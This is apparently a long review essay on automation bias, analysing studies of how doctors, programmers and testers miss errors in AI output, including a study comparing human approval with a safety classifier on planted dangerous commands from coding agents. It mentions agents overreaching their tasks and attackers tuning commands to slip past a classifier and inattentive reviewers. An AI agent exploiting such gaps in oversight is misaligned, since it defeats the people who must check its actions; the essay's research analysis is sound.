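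The experiment gives little support to Biro and colleagues' suggestion that the doctors' vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. Four errors in 18 drafts is a high rate, and if the order was random, doctors saw fewer than three sound drafts on average before the first error. They had little time to grow complacent within the session, although months of using similar tools at work could have made them so.

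A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison group of doctors writing their own replies to the same four patients, whose mistakes would have shown how hard the cases were. Most doctors would presumably ask more questions about a child with textbook signs of ketoacidosis, but only five of the 20 flagged the draft's failure to do so. Without the comparison, nobody can calculate how much of the two-thirds miss rate came from the draft rather than from hurried doctors, difficult cases or the absence of real patients.

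*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half saw the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Again, there was no comparison group of doctors working alone.

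Physicians who saw the altered suggestions scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who did not, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. That 11.6-point difference is averaged over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 23 points in the cases that contained them.

Every physician in the trial had taken the training, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done. It therefore can't show that the training failed, only that 20 hours of it and complete freedom to ignore the model did not eliminate the effect of the model's errors.

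### An AI that got steadily worse

An AI system may work well for months and then break, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in its inputs. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a breakdown in a single session. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

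The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate. Its advice was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, and then 50%. In the last ten, every recommendation was wrong, and as a further clue, the picture of the sound wave came from a different recording than the sound.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in that last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with it whenever they made a mistake, which was about 42% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since doctors also misjudge heart sounds on their own.

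Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half the participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves first. It should have made the breakdown obvious, because a doctor who answers first sees each disagreement with the AI directly. If a doctor is right 80% of the time alone and errs independently of the AI, the two will disagree on average on 2.6 of the first ten recordings and 8 of the last ten.

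Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help. The two groups performed about equally well over the whole session. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. That 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, estimated from the published averages and spreads, so it is not strong evidence that answering first did harm. But it makes a large benefit in that block very unlikely.

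The most useful evidence in the study is the answers the answer-first group wrote down before seeing the advice. The accuracy of these answers did not decline over the four blocks. This largely rules out tiredness or harder recordings as the reason for the group's worse final answers, even though the blocks always came in the same order. Participants gave up some of their correct answers after seeing the advice.

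Participants' confidence before seeing the advice fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to blame themselves for the disagreements. This fits the theory of learned trust only if the starting level of trust is very hard to shift. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, likewise conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

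*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study in which 94 radiographers and radiography students looked for fractures and other problems on X-rays, with an AI that was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's feedback. Their reported trust in the AI fell over the study, although each person saw just three examinations. The feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong.

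Beyond these two studies, the evidence for answering first is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites several experiments in which people used AI more appropriately when they formed their own view before seeing its recommendation. Answering first may work better when people have good reason to be sure of their initial view, but participants in the heart-sound trial rated their own skill at listening to hearts at the midpoint of the scale.

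### The label "AI"

People follow bad advice from other people too. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a human expert.

Goulas and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with over 1,300 teachers, who saw identical wrong grades labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The resulting gap was 22% larger under the AI label, so most of the gap appeared under the human label too.

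The two results are compatible. Detecting a difference of that size takes a very large experiment, so a smaller one could easily yield "similar" effects even when the label makes a modest difference. In both studies, most of the effect seems to come from receiving a wrong answer from a supposedly competent source.

Since the teachers saw the same grades under both labels, the difference in the gap must come from the label. The comparison doesn't show how teachers would respond to a wrong grade that came after or beside correct ones.

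### How often the advice was wrong

The experiments compare different things, and their error rates vary widely, but all are far higher than anyone would accept in an agent that runs commands.

| Study | Reviewers | How much of the AI's output was wrong | Cause that the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | None of the first 10 suggestions, then 30% | Wrong advice instead of right advice |
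| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | 50% of scans had a false finding | Wrong advice instead of none |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 trainee radiologists | 50% | Wrong advice instead of right advice, by level of training |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | 22% | None, because every doctor saw the same drafts |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | 50% of cases in one group | Wrong advice instead of right advice |
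| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 doctors and final-year students | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% | Falling reliability, and answering first |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | 43% | The same person's answer before and after advice |
| Goulas and colleagues | Over 1,300 teachers | The same wrong grades under both labels | The label |

High error rates make these studies poor guides to how often a professional would miss a rare error. But the studies do help with the question of cause, because wrong advice evidently misled professionals even when errors were common and no long run of correct advice came first. Radiologists accepted wrong suggestions when 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the longest correct run that any of these researchers deliberately arranged was ten items.

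Participants' belief that errors were rare is harder to rule out as an explanation. Schlicker's participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, Dratsch's radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions, and Kim's had seen five, so each group had some reason to expect few errors, regardless of what they saw later. Bowden and colleagues found that instructions alone could change how many people caught a failure in simulated air traffic control. A sales brochure could presumably have the same effect on hospital staff.

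The first-failure effect known from the simulators may also have raised these catch rates. Dratsch's average covers twelve errors per radiologist, and the last few came after many chances to notice that the AI could be wrong. Low stakes tend to lower catch rates, because a careless answer harmed no patient.

### Evidence that experts resist wrong advice

Ziadeh and Knoche's review most directly challenges the idea that professionals generally defer to AI. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers, people paid small sums for short online tasks, to judge such things as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave people with relevant training work they did not normally do, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic.

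Of the seven studies in which experts did a task from their own work, three found much weaker automation bias and four found little or none. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the bias in the other studies came from a lack of incentive to check. A crowd worker earns more by finishing quickly and loses nothing by accepting a wrong recommendation, so the checking-cost rule would also predict this bias.

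The count is a little unreliable, because the breakdown adds up to ten studies with automation bias, not nine. The review also can't separate the effects of motivation and skill, because the studies it compares differ in many ways. Crowd workers knew less than the experts and had less reason to care, and their tasks more often involved predictions about the future, which are harder to check than descriptions of the present.

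Biro's primary care doctors missed two thirds of the errors, even though answering patients' messages is part of their ordinary work. Dratsch's radiologists were also doing familiar work. The results from Kim's specialists and from the advanced trainees fit the review better. Expertise seems to protect people mainly when the error is obvious to someone with their training.

Professionals can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others. The model scored 92% by itself, so physicians who deferred to its every suggestion would have done far better. Goh and colleagues propose that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but they did not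 test this.

Large trials in real screening programmes are more reassuring than the laboratory work. MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, compared AI-supported mammogram reading with standard reading by two radiologists in nearly 106,000 women. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. If they had missed many more cancers where the AI flagged nothing, more women should have developed symptoms between screenings. But the rate of cancers found between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so any such losses were too small to outweigh the gains.

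## Experiments varying what reviewers saw before the error

Dratsch's radiologists all began with the same ten correct suggestions. Few researchers have compared groups that saw the same AI errors after different earlier output, and the largest such experiment found no effect.

### Three right answers or three wrong ones

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people on a crowd-work site to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and one figure "according to the AI", which participants marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared all ten figures themselves, so they could decide which ones were wrong.

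Half the participants first saw three correct figures, and the other half first saw three wrong ones. Everyone then saw the same seven figures in random order, four of which were wrong. On those seven, the two groups showed no meaningful difference in catch rate, false-alarm rate or accuracy.

With nearly 1,400 people in each group, chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. But the clean run was very short, and participants who had it still saw four wrong figures over all ten tables, while the others saw seven. Neither group had much reason to relax, so the result can't show what happens when errors are rare.

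The study could also have missed a brief effect. If the clean start lowered the catch rate by ten points on the fourth table and not at all afterwards, the average over seven tables would fall by only about 1.4 points, which might go undetected even in a study this large. Beck and colleagues can't examine the fourth table separately because their software did not record the order in which each person saw the tables.

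The kind of error mattered far more than the opening. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules, although every screen showed a summary of those rules. They also rejected one correct figure 79% of the time, because recognising it as correct required knowing how companies count emissions from electricity.

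Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Beck and colleagues describe this as reduced engagement, but this group was slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), a difference that disappeared in their fuller statistical model. In signal detection terms, these participants seem to have used a stricter criterion for rejecting. An approval prompt that demands an explanation only when the user refuses would likewise make refusing take more effort.

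A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The top 10% of participants received 75 pence on top of a basic payment of £1.95, so the bonus averaged about 7.5 pence per person. The checking-cost rule would not predict much extra effort for that amount.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes a week earlier. The sceptics among them rejected more figures, caught more errors, raised more false alarms and were more accurate overall. But four of the seven later figures were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57%, and accepting all seven 43%. If only 1% of the figures had been wrong, the same inclination would mostly have produced false alarms, so the finding is a poor reason to choose sceptics to review a reliable agent.

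### Meeting strengths or weaknesses first

An earlier, smaller experiment did find that what users see first matters. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gave 110 students a tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects. The students used it to decide whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Some students saw the tool's strengths first, and others saw its weaknesses first.

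Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, a statistically significant difference of roughly half a standard deviation. They also underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Showing the reasons behind the tool's answers did not reduce mistakes in either group.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led students to rely on the tool too much. That may be right, but the students who met the weaknesses first spent no more time on the task and ran no more searches, so there is little direct evidence that they checked harder. These students also worked on the difficult rules while still fresh. The measure covers mistakes on the whole list, including the opening rules, and does not separate tool errors that students accepted from correct results they rejected.

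Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) object in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* that Nourani's students chose what to inspect and could not correct the tool. They ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move each box.

In the first experiment, the AI placed 60% of its 40 boxes correctly. For some participants its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for others it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed at 60%. The order made a small difference on hard images where the AI's box was wrong, with participants' own boxes covering 19% of the AI's box when accuracy rose and 24% when it fell or stayed constant.

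People who saw early successes followed wrong boxes no more often than the group that saw constant accuracy. People who saw early errors were slightly more independent, but it is uncertain whether the early errors caused this, because that group also judged most of the wrong boxes earlier in the session.

The second experiment is a cleaner test, because everyone ended with the same 40 images in the same order. Before that, they had completed a session in which the AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. This history did not affect agreement with the AI in the final session, which was between 61% and 63% in all three groups. However, the researchers had told participants between sessions that the AI had been updated, so they may have sensibly put aside what they had learned about the old version.

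### A coding agent that fails openly, then silently

Software offers another way to vary what comes before an error, because a program can fail visibly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct function, one that failed the automatic checks, and one that passed them despite a hidden defect. The order varied between participants.

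Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over each function, they could read the code, try their own examples or question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

| Position of the hidden defect in the round | Defects fixed |
|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Directly after the visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After the visible failure and then one correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

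(These rows add up to 27, so one of the published counts is probably off by one.)

Overall, participants fixed about the same share of defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). But the difference between 50% and 9% was statistically significant in a test that allowed for several tasks coming from the same person (*p* = 0.046), and it remained so after an adjustment for task difficulty (*p* = 0.020). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly put people on guard and that a single success may have been enough to relax them again.

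The evidence for this is very thin. Six people produced all eleven results in the bottom row. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so one or two weak programmers among the six could have changed the result considerably. The share of people who fixed a defect also varied widely by task, from 8% to 75%.

The 9% figure is suspicious. If one success merely cancelled the effect of the failure, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%. None of the explanations of complacency predicts that people will be less watchful after a failure and a success than after no failure at all. An unlucky combination of people and tasks seems a more plausible explanation. If the true rates were 50% and 39%, an experimenter would need around 315 defects in each group to detect the difference reliably.

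The comparison of defects before and after a visible failure is also confounded. Each person had the same order in both rounds, so someone whose hidden defect came before the visible failure in round two had already seen the agent fail in round one. Only 18 of the 36 defects in the table's first row reached people who had not yet seen a visible failure.

A larger data set also gives little support to the idea that noticing one mistake changes how people treat the next item. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined people who revised their estimates after seeing AI recommendations. After an apparently obvious AI mistake, they revised their next estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. When the researchers adjusted for each person's usual behaviour and a few other factors, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points. Most of the original gap reflected which people recorded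 "obvious mistakes", because the study's definition required that the person had barely moved towards the AI's answer.

#### How the hidden defects got through

Dissanayake and colleagues' records of what participants did are more informative than the comparison of sequences. In one task, the agent's billing function ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants usually checked something, but often their checks could not have exposed the defect.

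| What happened with the 43 defects that participants did not fix | Number |
|---|---|
| They relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| They tested a particular risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

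Only six of the 43 cases were consistent with a reviewer not looking at all. In 34, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They believed the agent had succeeded again, which reinforces the feedback loop between trust and monitoring that Lee and See describe.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Longer checking may have helped them find defects, but some of the extra five minutes went to repairing them.

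The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants still went beyond the automatic checks on about 91% of tasks, but their checks were better targeted and they more often understood what they saw. One said that failing a task they had thought was fine made them suspect a trap. Every participant saw their results, so practice could also explain the improvement.

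### Errors that people notice or hear about

Perhaps people learn how reliable an AI is only from errors they notice or hear about, which would reconcile these findings. Beck's participants apparently received no feedback on their answers. Dissanayake's participants saw failed checks and later their own results, and Nourani's could watch the videos to see what the tool had missed.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of this idea. In its first experiment, 123 students answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, the AI always argued against the student's original answer,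 whether or not that answer was right.

Students changed their answer 95% of the time when the AI had a perfect record, 80% when its record was mixed, and 61% when it had always been wrong. When the student had been right and the AI argued for a wrong answer, 23 of 24 students gave in if the AI's previous four answers had been correct, and 15 of 21 gave in if two had been correct and two wrong. Students therefore caught the error about 4% and 29% of the time. These groups are small, and the fifth question was chosen because the student had felt unsure about it.

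An accurate record made the AI more persuasive only when people had feedback. Across the experiments, when people had feedback, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

Two findings complicate the apparent case for feedback. Beck's participants could see the evidence for themselves. If they caught the opening errors about as often as the later ones, those with the bad start rejected around two of the first three figures, so they had good reason to doubt the AI even though nobody confirmed it was wrong. Participants in Pesenti's second experiment evidently noticed errors too, because in the first session they agreed with the AI 42% of the time when it was usually wrong and 70% when it was usually right. The experience did not carry over in either case.

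The other problem lies in how Jones and colleagues arranged the questions. People without feedback can use agreement as a substitute. If a reviewer judges a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *r*, an AI does so with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *r*) + (2*r* − 1)*a*

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that agreement rises linearly with the AI's accuracy. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will agree with a perfect AI on 90% of questions and with a guessing AI on half. A reviewer who is guessing will agree with the AI 50% of the time, however accurate it is. Jones's students scored 49% on the original questions. The AI also agreed with each student on exactly two of the first four questions regardless of its accuracy, so they could not judge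 its accuracy from agreement. People may learn more about an AI's accuracy without feedback when they know the subject.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that the more a model had agreed with people on earlier cases, the more they followed it later. Participants predicted whether people on speed dates would want to meet again, with a model's help and no feedback. The model matched the majority's view on 40%, 70% or all of the first 20 cases, which the researchers had chosen because most people felt sure about them. The effect largely disappeared in another experiment where participants learned the model's overall accuracy after those cases.

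A reviewer's trust therefore depends on how correct the preceding run of output seems. A system that shares the reviewer's misconceptions will look more reliable than it is, because the reviewer will mistake its errors for correct answers.

An AI's record may matter mainly when reviewers cannot check an item directly, an explanation that fits the results better than feedback alone. Beck's participants could usually find the right figure in the table, so they had little need to judge the AI. Jones's students could not look up the answer to a probability puzzle and had to decide whom to believe. In Pesenti's first experiment, the order mattered only on images where the face was hard to find. This explanation is post hoc, though, and none of these researchers varied both feedback and the ease of checking. If it is right, a run of correct output should do more harm when a command hides its effects,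 as "python3 setup.py" does, than when the prompt shows the dangerous path.

#### Whether success lowers scrutiny or errors raise it

Jones and colleagues also question the usual account in which trust builds gradually. Their participants mostly relied heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance fell only once they had evidence that it was wrong. Reliance also rose somewhat in the first experiment, where the AI that was always right persuaded 80% of those it disagreed with in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth, but the larger changes were decreases. Pesenti found a small effect in the same direction, with early errors making people more independent and early successes not making them less so.

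On this account, a run of good commands merely gives a developer no reason to look harder. Distinguishing this from a true decline in scrutiny requires more than comparing a group that saw only correct output with a group that saw errors. It also requires a third group that saw no earlier output. People do report a decline. One of twelve regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Such memories are weak evidence of how carefully the person checked at the beginning.

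Known errors also affect whether people choose to use an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if the AI succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

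The six-cent drop in bids was modest. If the AI kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, the chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants wrote their own instructions for the AI, so they may also have doubted their own skill. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, although failing at something simple might seem more alarming. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI, and someone who bids less for a tool won't necessarily inspect its output more closely.

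### The missing experiments

No experiment found so far varies the length of a correct run of AI output before a fixed error while holding the number of errors and the time on task constant. Dissanayake's comparison comes closest, but it only compares having no correct tasks before the error with having one. Beck's run of correct output was three items long. Pesenti varied the accuracy of 40 earlier items, but even the most accurate version of the AI got a fifth of them wrong.

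An experiment could have everyone review 51 commands, the last of them harmful. For some people, one agent would produce all the commands, while for others, a new agent would take over for the last five. Both groups would be equally tired and would have seen equally few errors, but the agent that produced the harmful command would have a shorter clean record in the second group. If both groups caught the harmful command at the same rate, trust in that particular agent would be an unlikely cause of the misses, leaving tiredness, habit and the rarity of errors as possible causes.

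Similarly, no study with human readers appears to have kept one false claim in a document the same and varied whether the claims around it were true. The doctors in Biro's study overlooked dangerous advice in otherwise well-written replies, but none of them saw the same advice in a poor reply.

Dissanayake's records suggest one way correct surrounding output could keep people from noticing an error without making them trust the system more. Each hidden defect was in a function that otherwise worked. When participants reran the supplied example, they tested the parts that worked, got the right result and took it as evidence that the whole function was correct. A reader who checks two figures in a report and finds both correct could likewise take that as evidence that the third is correct.

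Correct claims around an error could also help the reader spot it. A wrong total is easier to notice beside the right components, and a false date may clash with true ones. An experimenter would therefore have to choose an error that the other claims neither contradict nor support, then surround it with true claims in one version and several false ones in another, keeping the length the same. If people relax because of what they have already read, surrounding true claims should make them less likely to catch an error at the end of the document but have little effect on whether they catch one in the first line.

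## Experiments placing one dangerous command among routine approvals

The closest test to the developer's fifty-first command is one Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

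Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check that now replaces most prompts in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

Each tester encountered one planted error without warning, so the test measured how people respond to a first failure, which few experiments with AI advice do. It had enough participants that the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is about two percentage points.

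### How much the earlier prompts explain

The drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% explains very little of the low overall rate, because testers were already missing 83% of the dangerous commands early on. If they had kept catching 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%.

Most of the misses also came before the fiftieth prompt. If no group of testers caught the dangerous command more than 17% of the time, the overall catch rate of 13.6% means that at most about 28% of testers saw it after fifty or more prompts. Even if 95% of that group missed it, more than 600 of the 910 misses must have happened earlier.

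This does not fully rule out the run of safe prompts as a cause. Anthropic does not define "early", and someone who has approved ten harmless requests may already have stopped reading. Testers who used coding agents in their own work may also have formed the habit of approving without reading there, months before the study. To test these possibilities, Anthropic would have had to show some people the dangerous command as their first prompt and recruit others who had never used an agent.

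The decline may not mean that individual testers became less careful, because Anthropic does not say whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. Suppose half the testers are careful readers who catch 29% of dangerous commands at any point in a session, and the other half are fast clickers who catch 5%. Early on, the two groups together catch 17%. If only the fast clickers get through fifty prompts before the session ends, the late rate is 5%, even though no tester has changed. Choosing the position at random would not fully solve this unless every tester lasted long enough to reach it. Tiredness could also explain the decline, since the late group had been working for longer.

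Two other explanations are weaker. Chance is unlikely because the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors even if the early figure came from only 200 people and the late one from 100. The late commands were also probably no harder to recognise than the early ones. If they had been, the classifier's rate should have fallen too, assuming that people and the classifier find the same commands hard.

The test also doesn't show what changed in the testers, if anything did, because Anthropic doesn't report their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they refused. If that rate was 3% throughout, roughly the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work, their sensitivity (*d′*) would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. If the rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity would have stayed at 0.9, and they would only have demanded more evidence before refusing.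 If they had left more prompts unread, the rate would have fallen to about 0.9%. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the testers' responses to all the harmless prompts, which the vendor presumably has.

### Whether the testers had reason to care

The files belonged to a test environment, so the testers, like the students in the simulators, had nothing to lose if they missed something. Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment might even be reasonable, regardless of what the same person would do at work.

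The 18 developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed, and the 115 they surveyed, said they adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the time available and the consequences of the action. They said they were stricter about destructive actions, privileged access and sensitive data. A developer working on their own project might therefore have refused more often than the testers did. But these are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers said they intended to do and what they did.

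The testers may also have been unable to understand the commands. They are described as "professional testers" in Anthropic's text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted in software developer Simon Willison's write-up of the results the next day. Someone who tests applications for a living may not know what a line of shell code will do, so that person's failure to catch a dangerous command is weak evidence of inattention.

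The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. But if they assumed the vendor was measuring how well they completed the coding work, they had a reason to let the agent keep working.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

The test appeared in the post announcing that the classifier would become the default. Months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had given approval fatigue as a reason for building the classifier. A low figure for human reviewers suited both the product and the argument for it, so the tester study would benefit from independent confirmation. Willison wants such confirmation for the company's separate claims about prompt injection, though he accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval.

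A stake in the results could most easily bias the figures unintentionally through the choice of commands. If the "clearly dangerous" commands resemble those the classifier's developers had in mind, 89% overstates the classifier's performance. An earlier evaluation somewhat supports this suspicion. According to gu-log (2026), a website that summarised the company's March figures, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its task. That is about nine actions, so the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier may also have improved between March and August.

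The March figures include a false-alarm rate, which the August test lacks. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. Its first stage alone had wrongly blocked 8.5% but missed only about 7% of the overstepping actions, so the full system raises fewer false alarms but misses more. Combining the 0.4% with the later 89% catch rate is risky because they come from different tests, but it gives a rough idea of scale. Among 1,000 actions of which 10 are harmful, such a classifier would block about 9 harmful and 4 harmless actions. The imaginary careful reviewer at the start of this subject stopped 8 harmful and 20 harmless ones.

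None of these doubts comes close to explaining the gap of 75 percentage points. Even if the study had understated people's catch rate by a factor of three, the true rate would be 41%, less than half the classifier's.

### A person and a classifier together

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

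| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

People are supposed to be useful behind an automated check because they make different mistakes. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. It seems that both tended to stop the same obvious commands and miss the same difficult ones.

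If every tester had seen a different command, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tests. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, two or three hard commands could account for all 116 of the classifier's misses, and the calculation would rest on much less evidence than it appears to.

For a reviewer who sees only the commands a classifier has let through, 5% is a more relevant catch rate than 13.6%, but even 5% may be an overestimate. The testers saw an unfiltered stream. Harmful commands would be rarer after filtering, and Sawyer and Hancock's phishing experiment suggests that people would then miss a larger share of them. The reviewer would therefore be unlikely to catch a command that an attacker had tuned to get past the classifier.

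### Approval studies in which harmful requests are common

People do much better when a large share of the requests are bad. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. They allowed or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. On average, they blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94% of those the task required.

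"Overreach" in this study covers some fairly mild behaviour. Thirty of the 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them probably welcomed the help. Excluding that action, the catch rate would have been 68%.

Another 44 people in Yan's study saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. Overreach made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for the group that saw all 18. Their catch rate was 53.9%, slightly lower than the other group's, although a prevalence effect would predict a higher one. The difference may be chance, and overreach was common for both groups, so this isn't much evidence against a prevalence effect at the low rates that matter for coding agents. It does suggest that cutting the number of prompts by nearly half isn't enough by itself to help people catch overreach.

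Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In many of the unsafe requests, the proposed step looked harmless but was unsafe because of something the agent had done earlier, such as filling a file with data the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
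|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are approximate because they treat each group's decisions as if one person had made them. More information made people somewhat better at telling safe from unsafe requests, but also much more inclined to refuse. The benefit of organising the facts is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays could plausibly be zero. The information also took time to read, and the median decision rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the organised display.

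Low stakes alone can't explain why Anthropic's testers caught so few bad requests. Hossain's volunteers were unpaid, Yan's participants received a flat $10, and neither group could do any real damage, yet they caught about half of the bad requests using ordinary prompts. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, whereas the people in these two studies only had to judge requests, many of which were bad.

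### The browser game

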